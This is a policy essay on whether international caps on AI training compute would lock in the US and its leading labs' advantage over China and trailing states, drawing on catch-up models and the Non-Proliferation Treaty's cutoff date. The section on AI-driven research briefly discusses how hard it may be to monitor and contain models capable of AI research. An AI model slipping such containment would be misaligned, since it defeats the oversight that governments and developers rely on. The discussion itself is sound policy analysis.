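In Britain, some commentators have made the opposite complaint. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, sided with President Trump's view that whoever wins AI wins. The fear is that America would slow down and China would not. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* disputes part of this complaint, on the grounds that slower American progress would also leave Chinese companies with less capable American models to use. The dispute does not apply to a cap that binds both countries, since neither could then lawfully race ahead.

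In a letter in Singapore's *Straits Times*, *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation* (2026), a freelance policy adviser objected to Amodei's language. The adviser thought it unrealistic to expect China to negotiate after calling it a "grave danger", and doubted that portraying China as an adversary would unite already anxious Western countries.

Governments outside the two leading states have shown more interest in who makes the rules. In July, 29 countries, including Indonesia, Pakistan, Laos and Kazakhstan, founded the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in Shanghai. Hajdari (2026), in *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit*, reports that Xi Jinping presented it as a response to developing countries' wish for a greater say. China runs the organisation from its own ministries, so membership may give those countries less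 influence than Xi promised.

Hajdari also describes a cable from that month in which US Secretary of State Marco Rubio told American diplomats to push back against talk of an American "kill switch" over technology, and to describe attempts to build rival AI systems from scratch as a waste of time and money. Five weeks earlier, Washington had ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users. A government that had followed both events would have good reason to want its own model. A low cap would stop it from building one that matched the leaders' models, so it would have to keep relying on theirs.

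### Whether the argument depends on bad faith

Much of this criticism would be weak if the leaders were sincere, because Li Yong's charge of a cover story, Sacks's charge of seeking protection and the suspicions about Anthropic's listing all assume bad motives. The complaint about chip controls does not, but Washington could resolve it by lifting the controls and leaving the cap in place.

The argument about stocks holds after both changes. Scher and colleagues had no company to protect, and their cap would still leave A with its advantage. Karpf accepts that Amodei believes what he writes but argues that all of Amodei's proposals benefit Anthropic.

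Sincere concern about safety could even make a leader's advantage last longer. Amodei rejects a pause partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". Someone who believes that has a safety reason, as well as a commercial one, to keep the lead the cap preserves for as long as the cap lasts. A leader who cared only about money might sell that lead for the right price. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks how China would react if the United States obtained the overwhelming advantage that Amodei wants. Declaring good intentions would probably not reassure China.

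Whether a trailing state would do better without a cap depends on whether it was catching up. The gap between the best American and Chinese models has been shrinking, but Anthropic points to China's shortage of chips. It cites an analysis projecting that Huawei will produce 4 percent as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent as much in 2027. It also argues that more computing power leads to better algorithms, so an advantage in chips grows over time.

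If Anthropic is right, a low cap would stop an American lead from growing, and China might gain from it even though Chinese newspapers would call it containment.

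## The view that binding the leaders is enough, at least to begin with

Defenders of a training cap answer the charge that it entrenches the leaders by pointing to what the leaders would lose. Scher and colleagues write that their plan "cedes the U.S. technological lead in AI", and they accept that loss because they expect a race to superintelligence to end much worse. On this view, a rule that stops the leaders from building their next models is hardly a way to keep them ahead. Some defenders add that a cap is only a first step and that further agreements can follow.

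### What the leaders would give up

A cap like the one in the MIRI draft would burden the United States from the first day. Chinese inspectors would work inside its data centres, and Scher and colleagues also expect costs to industry and financial markets. Share prices partly reflect the products investors expect a company to release, so a ban on the next model would lower them.

Even so, "cedes" overstates what would happen to the lead. American companies would keep the largest models in the world and lose only the right to build larger ones. Governments that have to bargain with the United States, or defend their networks against American software, would face the same models the day after the cap as the day before.

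The leaders would also keep using their chips. In August, the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, proposed that "pacing" AI should mean moving computing power and staff from risky automated research to running models and building applications. The leaders have the most computing power, so they could expand those uses the most.

Suppose state A's best model took 100 units of computation to train and state B's took 10. That ratio is roughly the American advantage over China in computing power, according to the Astral Codex Ten blog post *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*. The table shows what each state gives up in three possible races under a cap so low that neither may train a larger model.

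| | A's best model after three years | B's best model after three years | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Widening race:** A triples its training compute every year, B doubles it | 2,700 | 80 | 34 times |
| **Even race:** both double it | 800 | 80 | 10 times |
| **Narrowing race:** A doubles it, B triples it | 800 | 270 | 3 times |
| **Cap** | 100 | 10 | 10 times |

Defenders of this view are right that the leader gives up the most in absolute terms. A gives up at least 700 units in every race, while B never gives up more than 260. But B can give up more relative to what it already has. In the narrowing race, B gives up growth worth 26 times its present model, while A gives up only 7 times its own.

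B also ends every race with a model at least eight times as large as its model under the cap. A state that mainly wants better software for its hospitals, and cares little about who is ahead, would see the cap as a loss. The MIRI draft reduces this loss somewhat, because its technical body could authorise training above the cap for purposes such as medical technology, unless the United States or China vetoed it.

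### The race as the point of comparison

Defenders of a cap say critics should compare it with a continued race rather than with equality, which nobody has offered the trailing states. If the race would widen A's lead over B from 10 times to 34, a cap that holds the lead at 10 times leaves B in a better relative position.

The best evidence that the gap is widening concerns chips. Anthropic wrote in May that the gap in computing power "appears to be widening", citing a study which found that the United States could have about 11 times as much as China's AI sector if it tightened its chip controls. It also reported that executives at leading Chinese laboratories feared falling further behind for lack of chips. Anthropic was lobbying for tighter controls, so it had a reason to present the existing ones as effective. It estimated a much smaller gap between models, of several months or more,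 and attributed the closeness to smuggled or rented chips and to distillation. Chinese developers have kept up so far with far fewer chips, but it is uncertain whether they can continue to do so.

AI that helps to build its successors could change the answer. Anthropic expects it to strengthen the advantage of having more chips. IFP worries about a growing gap between the models a leading company uses internally and those it releases, though it calls the danger speculative. Scher and colleagues think whoever built a superintelligence and kept control of it might gain unrivalled economic and military power, with perhaps one to ten people in charge. A trailing state that believed this would be foolish to reject a cap just because it left the other side 10 times ahead.

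The race is a flawed baseline for judging a cap because the leader can influence how the race goes. The United States decides whether to sell China chips, and IFP recommends closing gaps in the chip controls to extend the American lead. Each new restriction makes the race worse for China, so any given cap looks more generous. A Chinese negotiator could fairly reply that a cap should be compared with a race in which China could buy chips freely.

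### Safety for the states that are behind

Scher and colleagues argue that a superintelligence built anywhere would threaten everyone, so a trailing state has as much to lose from a disaster as the state that causes it, and less power to prevent one. They note that many experts put the chance of human extinction from AI at around 10 percent, and that Amodei has given 10 to 25 percent for a civilisation-scale catastrophe.

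A rough calculation shows how much a trailing state should be willing to sacrifice to avoid such a risk. Let p be the chance of catastrophe in a race and q the chance under a cap. Let V be the value of everything in the country's future if no catastrophe happens, including all that has nothing to do with AI, and suppose a catastrophe leaves nothing. The state does better under the cap if

(1 − q) × V(cap) > (1 − p) × V(race).

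If p is 10 percent and q is 1 percent, the state gains from the cap as long as its capped future is worth more than 91 percent of its future after a race that ends well. If p is 25 percent, the figure falls to 76 percent. V covers the whole life of the country, so being stuck in second place in AI would have to do enormous damage to outweigh the gain in safety. But if a government puts p at 1 percent, the same as q, the cap brings it no gain in safety.

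Governments may revise their estimates of the risk from AI. In *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, Leicht and Singer (2026) interpret Beijing's rejection of a slowdown partly as opposition to American containment. Singer expects this position may change as Chinese companies find signs of catastrophic risk in their own models.

This is a good reason for a government that takes the risk seriously to sign a cap, but a poor defence of the cap's terms. A trailing state would be just as safe, and perhaps safer, under an agreement that also made the leaders cut or share what they have. Scher and colleagues admit that leaving chips in place shortens the time a country would need to break the agreement and build a superintelligence. If governments decommissioned the chips and the factories that supply them, rebuilding might take a decade or more.

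A cap would also leave existing models in place, so it would not protect anyone from them. Anthropic warned that if a Chinese laboratory had been first to build a model like its Mythos Preview, which finds and combines software vulnerabilities by itself, the Chinese government could have used it to get further into critical American infrastructure. An official in Beijing could make the same argument about the American company that built it first.

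### Complaints from both capitals

President Trump attacked Amodei's September plan while Beijing was calling it a bid for American hegemony. He called the people asking for a slowdown a negative force, according to *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (Stanciuc, 2026). *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) reports that he and his allies also dismissed the safety concerns as overblown or self-serving.

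Leavy, the British commentator who called the plan a gift to China, argues that developers can win the race by reaching superintelligence first or by supplying the open-weight models on which everyone else builds, and that China already leads in open-weight models. People downloaded Alibaba's Qwen models three billion times in six months. Amodei wants every model to have an owner who can withdraw it. That is impossible once anyone can download the weights, so Leavy thinks the plan would stop American developers from competing in open-weight models. A low training cap would also preserve this Chinese advantage, since people could keep using the Qwen models they already have.

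The usual reply to the American critics is that a cap would bind China as well. Astral Codex Ten says that most people who discuss a pause want a mutual one. It quotes the campaign group Pause AI, which wants a treaty that includes China and expects China to want one too, as long as the treaty also stops everyone else. Astral Codex Ten estimates that the more modest rules that safety advocates want would change the race with China by perhaps 1 or 2 percent.

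Criticism from both governments doesn't show that the plan is balanced, because they objected to different parts of it. Trump objected to slowing American companies, and Beijing objected above all to the chip restrictions in the same essay. A plan that slowed American companies and restricted chips could leave each country worse off than it would like.

Critics of a mutual cap may also disagree about how the race would go without one. An American who expects the lead to widen will complain that the cap holds it at 10 times when it could have reached 34. A Chinese official who expects the lead to narrow will complain that it could have fallen to 3. At most one of them is right about the race, and neither complaint is evidence that 10 times is a fair place to stop. Trump's opposition does count against Beijing's claim that the September plan was an American government strategy.

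### Freezing first and bargaining later

A more modest defence accepts that a cap leaves the leaders ahead and treats the cap as the first step. Governments could stop growth by agreeing on little more than a number, whereas dividing what already exists would require them to decide how many chips are worth one closed model and what to do about researchers, who can move abroad. Scher and colleagues add that inspectors can check whether someone is training a new model far more easily than whether an old one is doing dangerous work. Members would also have to register their large chip clusters under a cap, which would produce the inventory needed for any later cuts.

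In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, written for the AI Futures Project, Lifland (2026) argues that the United States should pause AI research and development as soon as possible, before any treaty, to buy time and show China that it is serious. Lifland wants the United States to then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown, and the MIRI draft is one of the deals Lifland has in mind.

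Pausing first would be a real concession. Scher and colleagues estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months if the United States stopped alone, so the American lead would shrink during the talks. A mutual freeze would preserve that lead. Betz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition*, reports that Amodei would support a pause only as part of a verifiable global freeze that includes China. His fear of authoritarian states explains the condition, which also happens to protect Anthropic's position.

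If the talks failed because China seemed determined to race, Lifland would want the United States to resume as slowly as it could without losing, while trying to slow China down. China would therefore negotiate under the threat of more restrictions like those it already resents.

Scher and colleagues set out a longer sequence in six stages, which they call hypothetical and do not recommend as such:

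1. The United States and China issue a joint declaration, promise not to be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and begin tracking chips.
2. They exchange confidential yearly reports on their most important AI systems and data centres, and give notice of large training runs.
3. They negotiate the cap and the other limits, and test ways of checking how chips are used.
4. The full agreement takes effect.
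5. Governments work on making superintelligence safe, and on problems such as unemployment and the concentration of power.
6. The world develops superintelligence with those solutions in place.

No stage reduces anyone's models or chips, though two ideas come close to sharing. In the second stage, countries would pool resources so that they could benefit from AI without building everything themselves. Scher and colleagues also mention an AI project under global monitoring among the conditions that might end the restrictions, but they do not say who would own its results.

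The draft offers trailing states something for joining. Members may keep owning, making and using AI chips under supervision, while non-members may not. Sales of chips between members would normally be approved, which could help a state like China, although the clause does not oblige the United States to lift its own export controls. Members get no access to the leaders' models, or to any other model they did not train, unless the owner agrees. Much of the benefit of joining is therefore avoiding a penalty that the members themselves would impose.

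Trailing states would also have little power to insist on a further step. The Council must invite all members to a review conference every three years, but it need not adopt any amendments they recommend. The United States and the Soviet Union did move from a freeze on missile launchers in 1972 to large cuts in 1991, but each had an arsenal that the other wanted to reduce. A trailing state under a cap would have much less to trade, because it would already have given up its plans to build larger models.

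A member state also could not easily threaten to leave. It must give 12 months' notice and, before it goes, hand over its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment or make them permanently unusable. After it left, other members could still use sanctions or, as a last resort, force if they had credible evidence that it was trying to build a superintelligence. These rules make sense as protection against a state that leaves in order to race, but they would also bind a state that left because the promised fairer deal never came. To make the first step reliable, the treaty would need a date for cuts to begin, or a date for the cap to lapse if the leaders had not agreed to cuts, and the six stages include neither.

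## How long the spared advantages would last

A frontier model becomes outdated only when better ones replace it, so a cap that prevents this would keep it current. How long its owner would benefit depends on how soon rivals could match it with models trained within the cap. Chips, skills and data lose their value in other ways, and a training cap affects each differently.

### How quickly models age without a cap

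Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, combines the results of many tests into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Every model at the top of that index since 2023 has been American. Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, and the gap has ranged from four to 14 months.

Open-weight models, many of them Chinese, are also close behind. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts them an average of four months behind the best closed models since January 2026, and six to seven months behind in cyber capabilities as of October. *How far behind are open models?*, which uses 17 benchmarks, finds a lag of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see. Developers can train towards public tests, so the longer lag is probably more accurate.

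Amodei said in May that China was six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Ten weeks later, the Chinese company Moonshot released a model that rivalled Anthropic's and OpenAI's best on key benchmarks, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). Epoch AI's October figure suggests Amodei's estimate was still about right for cyber skills.

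These figures all measure the backward-looking gap, which is how long ago the leader had what the follower has now. scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* distinguishes this from the forward-looking gap, which is how long the follower will take to reach what the leader has now. In a steady race the two are about equal, so the owner of today's best model can expect a Chinese rival to match it in roughly seven months. On the day a cap took effect, China would still be seven months behind, but it might need years to catch up.

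### The catch-up time under a cap

A simple formula gives a rough idea of how many years. Let T be the FLOP that went into the leader's best model, C the cap, and g the factor by which better algorithms and data cut the FLOP needed for a given capability each year. After t years, a new model trained at the cap is as good as one that would have taken C × g^t FLOP with the old methods. It matches the leader's old model when C × g^t equals T, which gives

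t = ln(T/C) / ln(g),

where ln is the natural logarithm.

Developer A's model in the earlier example took 5 × 10^26 FLOP. That is also Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, the largest training run whose size it lists as known. Companies publish little about their newest models, so some may be larger. If g is 3, a common estimate, then under a cap of 10^24 FLOP, T/C is 500 and the catch-up time is 6.21/1.10, or about 5.7 years. Under a cap of 10^25 FLOP, it is about 3.6 years.

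| Yearly gain in efficiency (g) | Catch-up time, cap of 10^24 | Catch-up time, cap of 10^25 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no progress) | Never | Never |
| 1.5 | 15 years | 9.6 years |
| 2 | 9 years | 5.6 years |
| 3 | 5.7 years | 3.6 years |
| 10 | 2.7 years | 1.7 years |
| 60 | 1.5 years | 1 year |

All the times in the table are longer than seven months. At g = 3 and a cap of 10^24, A's model would stay ahead of newly trained ones about ten times as long as in the present race.

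Finke assumes that a state with enough chips to train at the limit would be roughly level with the leaders. That is true only after the catch-up time has passed, because until then the leaders still have better models than the limit allows anyone to train.

The progress that lets a trailing state catch up also weakens the cap. At g = 3, a lawful run of 10^24 FLOP would match Grok 4 after 5.7 years, and after ten years it would match a model trained with more than 100 times Grok 4's compute. Governments that fear more capable models would have to prevent this. They could slow g, as the MIRI draft tries to do by restricting research, or they could lower the cap, which Barnett says they must do if dangerous models become trainable below it. If they lowered the cap by a factor of g every year, C × g^t would never grow and the trailing state would never catch up.

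A cap that kept new models from passing today's best would keep the owners of today's best models ahead. Scher and colleagues expect that a halt might have to last decades. A trailing state that signed such an agreement could not expect to catch up through better algorithms, because the agreement would be meant partly to prevent such improvements.

### How fast training methods improve

If research continued, the catch-up time would depend heavily on g, which nobody knows well. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho collects estimates of g ranging from about 1.1 to 300 a year, including error bars. Ho's best guess is 10, with an 80 percent chance that g is between 2 and 50. Comparing OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b with GPT-3 avoids some of the statistical trouble. The two took about the same training compute, but gpt-oss-20b does much better on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice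 exam, which implies a gain of 2 to 5 times a year.

*The Price of Progress* (2025) also estimates about 3, based on the falling cost of running open models after adjusting for cheaper hardware. This measures how efficiently models run, so it supports a g of 3 only indirectly.

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives the highest figure in the table. The estimate comes from successive models that each reached a given score with less training compute than any before them. This is close to the situation of a trailing state, which would also be trying to reach a level that others have already passed. But some of those models probably learned from stronger models' answers, and a leader could cut off access to those answers.

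Some training methods bring larger gains in larger runs, so a cap might reduce g even if research were free. Ho reports an experiment in which the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design, the LSTM, at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. Part of the measured progress therefore came from developers making their runs bigger every year, which a cap would stop. The same experiment implies a yearly gain of 2.23 at 10^23 FLOP, but this estimate relies on extrapolating across five orders of magnitude. At that rate, catching up under a cap of 10^24 would take 7.7 years.

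Researchers also need computing power for their experiments. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) covers 36 pretraining techniques used in two open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each technique, Barnett added up the FLOP used in the original paper's experiments and estimated the power of the hardware. The Transformer paper needed about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, which is 25,000 times less than the MIRI draft's cap, and one machine with eight graphics processors. Nine of the techniques are faster ways of doing the same arithmetic, so they needed almost no FLOP, although some needed many chips for testing.

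Barnett then asked how many of the techniques researchers could have developed under various compute limits. A limit equal to the compute used to train GPT-2, a 2019 model, would have excluded only about half of them. A limit of eight H100 chips, half the smallest cluster that the MIRI draft would register, would have excluded about the same share. Barnett concluded that compute caps alone would probably not slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that American chip controls were unlikely to slow it in rival states either. If that is right, a trailing state already has enough hardware to keep improving its methods, and restrictions on research would do more than the cap to preserve the leaders' advantage.

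The study probably understates the compute needed to develop a new technique, since it includes only published experiments and leaves out failed attempts and later tests on larger models. It also covers only techniques found in open models. The compute used to develop new techniques was growing by a factor of about 2.5 a year, and on that trend the typical technique would need 10^24 FLOP by 2028. But researchers with less compute would probably learn to use it more efficiently.

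Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* describes contrary evidence from a University of Chicago team. The team found that the largest past advances needed a lot of compute to develop and test, and that researchers could not simply have scaled them up from small versions. Under a low cap, small improvements might therefore continue while large ones became rarer, and g might fall below 3 but stay above 1.

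### Complications the formula leaves out

The formula assumes that the trailing developer's methods are as good as those the leader used for its old model. If they are a third as efficient and g is 3, catching up takes an extra year. The formula can leave out post-training improvements if everyone gets them, because they improve the leader's old model and a new model at the cap equally. They matter if the leader has better post-training techniques or more compute for post-training.

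Distillation could shorten the wait. In Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Ho considers it the best hope for developers trying to compete with a tenth of the leaders' compute, and guesses that it can cut the compute they need several times over. A fivefold saving would reduce the wait from 5.7 years to 4.2.

Distillation works less well as the student model gets smaller. DeepSeek's R1 scored 71.5 percent on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, while a student model about one twenty-fifth of its size scored 33.8 percent. Ho would be surprised if a student a hundred times smaller kept the same broad abilities. Leaders could also stop selling access to their best models but still distil those models themselves, so A could use its old model's answers to train a better model at the cap than B could.

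Open-weight models change the size of the leaders' advantage more than its duration. B's open-weight model in the earlier example was trained with 4 × 10^24 FLOP, and at g = 3 a new model trained at a cap of 10^24 FLOP would pass it after about 15 months. Everyone could use B's model until then, but after that it would no longer help anyone catch up with A.

The capability gap may also be much smaller than the gap in training compute suggests. Epoch AI finds that the best open-weight models have been about eight index points behind the leading models since January, roughly the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. If a cap took effect now, people in every country could still download models that close to the best. The leaders would keep their advantage for years, but it would amount to a few months' progress. If Anthropic's plan for a lead of 12 to 24 months worked, a later cap would preserve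 a much larger advantage.

### Installed compute

Chips lose their importance differently from models, because a training cap does not stop anyone from buying more chips. The leaders' present advantage in chips is large. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates from customs records that 72 percent of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including chips China makes itself. Five American companies held about 71 percent of the world total at the end of 2025.

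By then, chipmakers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. China's share was probably around 2 million, about a third of it smuggled. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI alone was using 1.7 million. Chinese companies also rent chips abroad, so they can use more than China's share.

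The stock of AI chips is growing so fast that today's chips will soon be a small part of it. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* reports that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter is growing by a factor of 2.5 each year. When sales grow at a steady rate, the total stock ends up growing at the same rate. At that rate, today's chips would make up 40 percent of the stock's computing power after one year, 16 percent after two, 6 percent after three and 1 percent after five, even if none of them wore out.

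OpenAI's computing power has grown even faster. At the end of 2023 it had the equivalent of about 103,000 H100s, 6 percent of what it was using two years later. Old chips fall behind sooner when used to run AI agents. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that capacity for this work grew 4.6 times in a year while raw computing power grew 2.6 times, because newer hardware is better suited to it.

A lasting advantage in chips therefore depends on continued buying. If today's world stock is 100 units, the United States has 72 and China has 10. After three years at G = 2.5, the total would be about 1,560 units. If the new chips were divided like the old ones, the American lead would still be about 7 to 1. If 45 percent of the new chips went to the United States and 35 percent to China, the lead would fall to 1.4 to 1.

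A split that favourable to China is unlikely at present. Huawei's output is already tiny compared with Nvidia's, and Epoch AI expects it to fall to perhaps 1 percent of Nvidia's by 2028 if Huawei cannot get foreign memory chips. American export controls also restrict China's purchases of Nvidia chips. Without these obstacles, China could expand quickly. Finke notes that the fastest frontier data centre so far took about four months to build.

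A limit on chip production like the one in the MIRI draft could hold production close to the replacement rate. G would then be about 1, and the 7 to 1 ratio could last as long as the limit. Under an agreement that capped only training, the ratio would depend on the market and export controls.

OpenAI used about half of its 2025 compute to serve customers and the other half for research, including training. If a low training cap left most of the research compute idle, OpenAI could use it to run existing models and serve nearly twice as many people or AI agents. A trailing developer could make the same switch, but with fewer chips.

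### Researchers and know-how

Skills can fade when nobody uses them. The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued this about nuclear weapons in a 1995 article, *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, based on the historical record and designers' recollections. Much of the knowledge needed to build a bomb, they argued, is tacit, meaning that people learn it through practice and have never fully written it down. The spy Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union detailed information about the American plutonium bomb, but the Soviets still took about four years to build their own. Britain took more than five, although British scientists had worked on the American project.

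MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that if nuclear weapons designers retired without training successors, a later generation would have to reinvent part of the craft. They thought a ban on testing could also cause some of this loss, even if the weapons remained.

Training a very large AI model probably involves tacit knowledge too. Engineers have to keep tens of thousands of chips working together for months, notice early when a run is going wrong, and decide whether to restart it. Under a cap of 10^24 FLOP, which 1,000 chips can reach in 12 days, nobody would practice these skills. The leaders would lose the most, because few people elsewhere have them.

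I would expect the loss to be slower than in weapons design.

Much of the know-how for training models is in software that companies can keep and test at a smaller scale. Running old models for customers would still give engineers practice with very large groups of chips. An existing model could also read a company's records of past training runs and advise new staff.

Know-how also spreads between developers. Ho points out that a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's protein-structure model, within seven months of its release. Several companies built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first one. A cap would not stop this copying, so trailing developers could keep learning what the leaders had done, while the leaders learned little more about very large runs.

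Leading companies attract researchers from elsewhere. Early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, after adjusting for living costs, and most Chinese researchers who go to American institutions stay. A cap would remove one attraction, the chance to work on the largest models, but the companies with the most customers could still pay the most.

### Data

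A training cap could make good data more valuable, because developers would have to compete on how they use the permitted FLOP. Ho thinks better data may explain most of the recent gains in training efficiency. OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data, including practice environments in which models learn by trial and error.

The owners of the most popular models would also keep collecting records of how people use them, and could use their exempt models to write training material. Trailing developers have good substitutes for some of this in the public web, open datasets and the answers of open-weight models, but they have no equivalent of a leader's private records from hundreds of millions of users. A training cap is more likely to increase the leaders' advantage in data than in any of the other three stocks.

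### Old models that do new research

So far, old models have been products that rivals slowly matched. But AI now writes most of the code at the leading laboratories and does a growing share of their research, so a model exempt from the cap could help its owner develop better training methods.

The laboratories' use of AI is rising quickly. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October that OpenAI researchers' spending on coding agents, valued at list prices, had been doubling about every month. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reported that the share of working days on which contributors to Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, added code that would normally take very high effort rose from about 2 percent in the second quarter of 2025 to about 8 percent a year later.

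IFP describes an open-ended AI safety project on which Anthropic's models improved performance by 97 percent, while two human researchers with a similar time budget of five to seven days improved it by 23 percent. Leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic have estimated that AI research will be fully automated by 2028. In a simple forecast by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, more than 99 percent of AI research tasks are automated in 2032.

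It is less clear how much this speeds up overall progress. IFP noted that Anthropic's own tests suggest its Mythos models have set a new, higher trend, while Epoch AI's independent tests showed no acceleration as of August 2026. Epoch AI's Phil Trammell has argued that the difficulty of dividing up work and combining the results could hold back millions of AI researchers.

Under a cap, even a modest speed-up could keep the leader ahead after its old model becomes obsolete. Suppose A's old model helps A improve its methods sixfold each year while B's improve threefold, and that neither learns from the other. With a cap of 10^24 FLOP, A's new models would pass its old one after about 3.5 years. B's new models would pass it after 5.7 years, but by then A's newest model would be equivalent to one trained with 50 times as much compute as B's.

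The difference between the two rates would probably be smaller in practice. B could copy some of A's methods, and it could use an open-weight model only a few months behind A's to do its own research. But A would have more chips, so it could run more AI researchers at once. In April, Ho described the gains from using AI to do research as perhaps noticeable but not game-changing, and expected that to change within a few years. Ho thought the capability gap might then widen even if the compute gap stayed the same.

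Limits on training would not stop this, because a model that can do AI research could drive rapid progress through inference alone, as Barnett points out in *The Closing Window*. Restrictions on research would also work less well, since inspectors can interview human researchers but would have to monitor the AI models' activity. Barnett suggests checking data centres for prohibited work or allowing them to run only approved models. The checks might have to cover even small clusters, and Barnett warns that containing models capable of AI research could prove prohibitively difficult once they exist.

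## The Non-Proliferation Treaty's 1967 cutoff date and its effects

The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty used a cutoff date of 1 January 1967 to decide which states would receive a certain legal status. Five states received it and have kept it since the treaty took effect in 1970, and no other state has gained it. By contrast, the advantages that a training cap leaves in place might fade within a few years if research continued.

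### How five states qualified

The treaty divides its members into two groups. Non-nuclear-weapon states promise not to make or acquire nuclear weapons, and they accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Nuclear-weapon states may keep theirs, but Article I bars them from transferring the weapons to anyone or helping other states to make them (UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, *Text of the Treaty*). In Article VI, all members promise to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament, but the article sets no deadline.

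Under Article IX(3), a country counts as a nuclear-weapon state only if it had "manufactured and exploded a nuclear weapon or other nuclear explosive device" before 1 January 1967. Five had done so: the United States in 1945, the Soviet Union in 1949, Britain in 1952, France in 1960 and China in 1964, a little over two years before the cutoff.

*The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty* (Shaker, 1980), a history by an Egyptian diplomat who took part in the Geneva negotiations, traces how this rule changed from draft to draft. The American draft of August 1965 defined a nuclear state as one with independent power to use nuclear weapons as of a certain date, and left the date blank. The Soviet draft a month later had no date and referred only to states "possessing" nuclear weapons. Britain objected that a state could then put off joining until it had built a bomb.

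The United States and the Soviet Union filled in the cutoff date, 1 January 1967, in the identical drafts they presented on 24 August 1967. The date was almost eight months past by then, and 18 months past when the treaty opened for signature on 1 July 1968. A state could therefore no longer gain recognition as a nuclear-weapon state by building a bomb. If the negotiators had chosen the day the treaty took effect, any government close to a test would have had a reason to hurry.

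Alva Myrdal, the Swedish delegate, doubted that one treaty could fit countries as different as the superpowers, the smaller nuclear powers, the states that could build a bomb and the states that plainly could not. The final text ignored these differences. Shaker observes that the text also turned a distinction of fact into one of law. A country that tested after the cutoff date could join only as a non-nuclear-weapon state, and would have to give up its weapons. Changing that rule would require an amendment, which any of the five nuclear-weapon states can veto.

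### India's objection

The Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament's *Final Verbatim Record of the Three Hundred and Thirty-Fourth Meeting* (1967) contains a speech by India's delegate in Geneva, V.C. Trivedi, attacking the August draft five weeks after it appeared. Trivedi argued that new nuclear states appear because existing ones keep producing nuclear weapons. Britain and France had once told a UN disarmament committee that the spread would stop only if the existing powers ended production. Trivedi objected that the draft instead gave a few states a "tacit licence" to enlarge their arsenals while barring states without nuclear weapons from acquiring them.

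A UN resolution had asked for a balance of obligations between nuclear and non-nuclear states. Trivedi saw no balance "between a platitude on the one hand and a prohibition on the other", since the five nuclear powers offered only good intentions about disarmament. Trivedi answered the argument that these powers would never accept limits by saying it was just as unrealistic to expect other countries to welcome a treaty that bound only them.

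India wanted the five to freeze their stocks at the existing level and everyone to stop making new weapons. Trivedi did not demand that the five disarm at once.

*The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Mexican Amendments* (Burr, 2018) traces the treaty's disarmament article, Article VI, to non-nuclear states' fear of "being frozen indefinitely into second class status". Mexico proposed amendments in September 1967, and the final text included the article. India still considered its disarmament commitment too weak. When the UN General Assembly endorsed the treaty in June 1968 by 95 votes to 4, India was among 21 states that abstained. The IAEA also lists France, Argentina, Brazil and Spain among the abstentions.

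India's objections to the treaty were less principled than its speeches suggested. *NPT@50*, a study by the New Delhi defence institute IDSA, draws on government papers from April 1968. In one, the diplomat M.A. Husain conceded that it was hard to justify putting disarmament into a treaty about the spread of weapons, but advised keeping the argument because it would explain India's refusal to sign. A committee of senior officials told the delegation to vote for stronger disarmament clauses and then say that they did not go far enough. Among the interests at stake, the study lists China's ability to keep building nuclear weapons while India, having missed the 1967 cutoff, could join only without them.

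India had also considered nuclear weapons long before the treaty. Weiss, in *India and the NPT*, quotes Homi Bhabha, the founder of India's atomic programme, telling a colleague, "We must have the capability." Bhabha added that talk of Gandhi and non-violence could come afterwards.

These records weaken India's claim to have acted on principle, but not its complaint about the cutoff date. The date did allow China to have nuclear weapons while denying them to India, which China had attacked in 1962.

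On 18 May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device underground, calling the test peaceful and citing possible uses in mining and earth-moving. It tested five more devices on 11 and 13 May 1998, and this time declared itself a nuclear-weapon state. *Against Nuclear Apartheid* (Singh 1998), published in the American journal *Foreign Affairs*, defended the tests. Jaswant Singh was a senior adviser to the prime minister, so the essay presents the Indian government's own position.

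Singh objected most to the 1995 decision by the treaty's members to extend it indefinitely, beyond its original 25-year term. He argued that this made the five arsenals legitimate for ever. India could have accepted having an untested nuclear option while nuclear weapons had no such approval, but not afterwards. Singh also asked why deterrence should work for Western countries and not for India. India would accept either disarmament by everyone or "equal and legitimate security for all".

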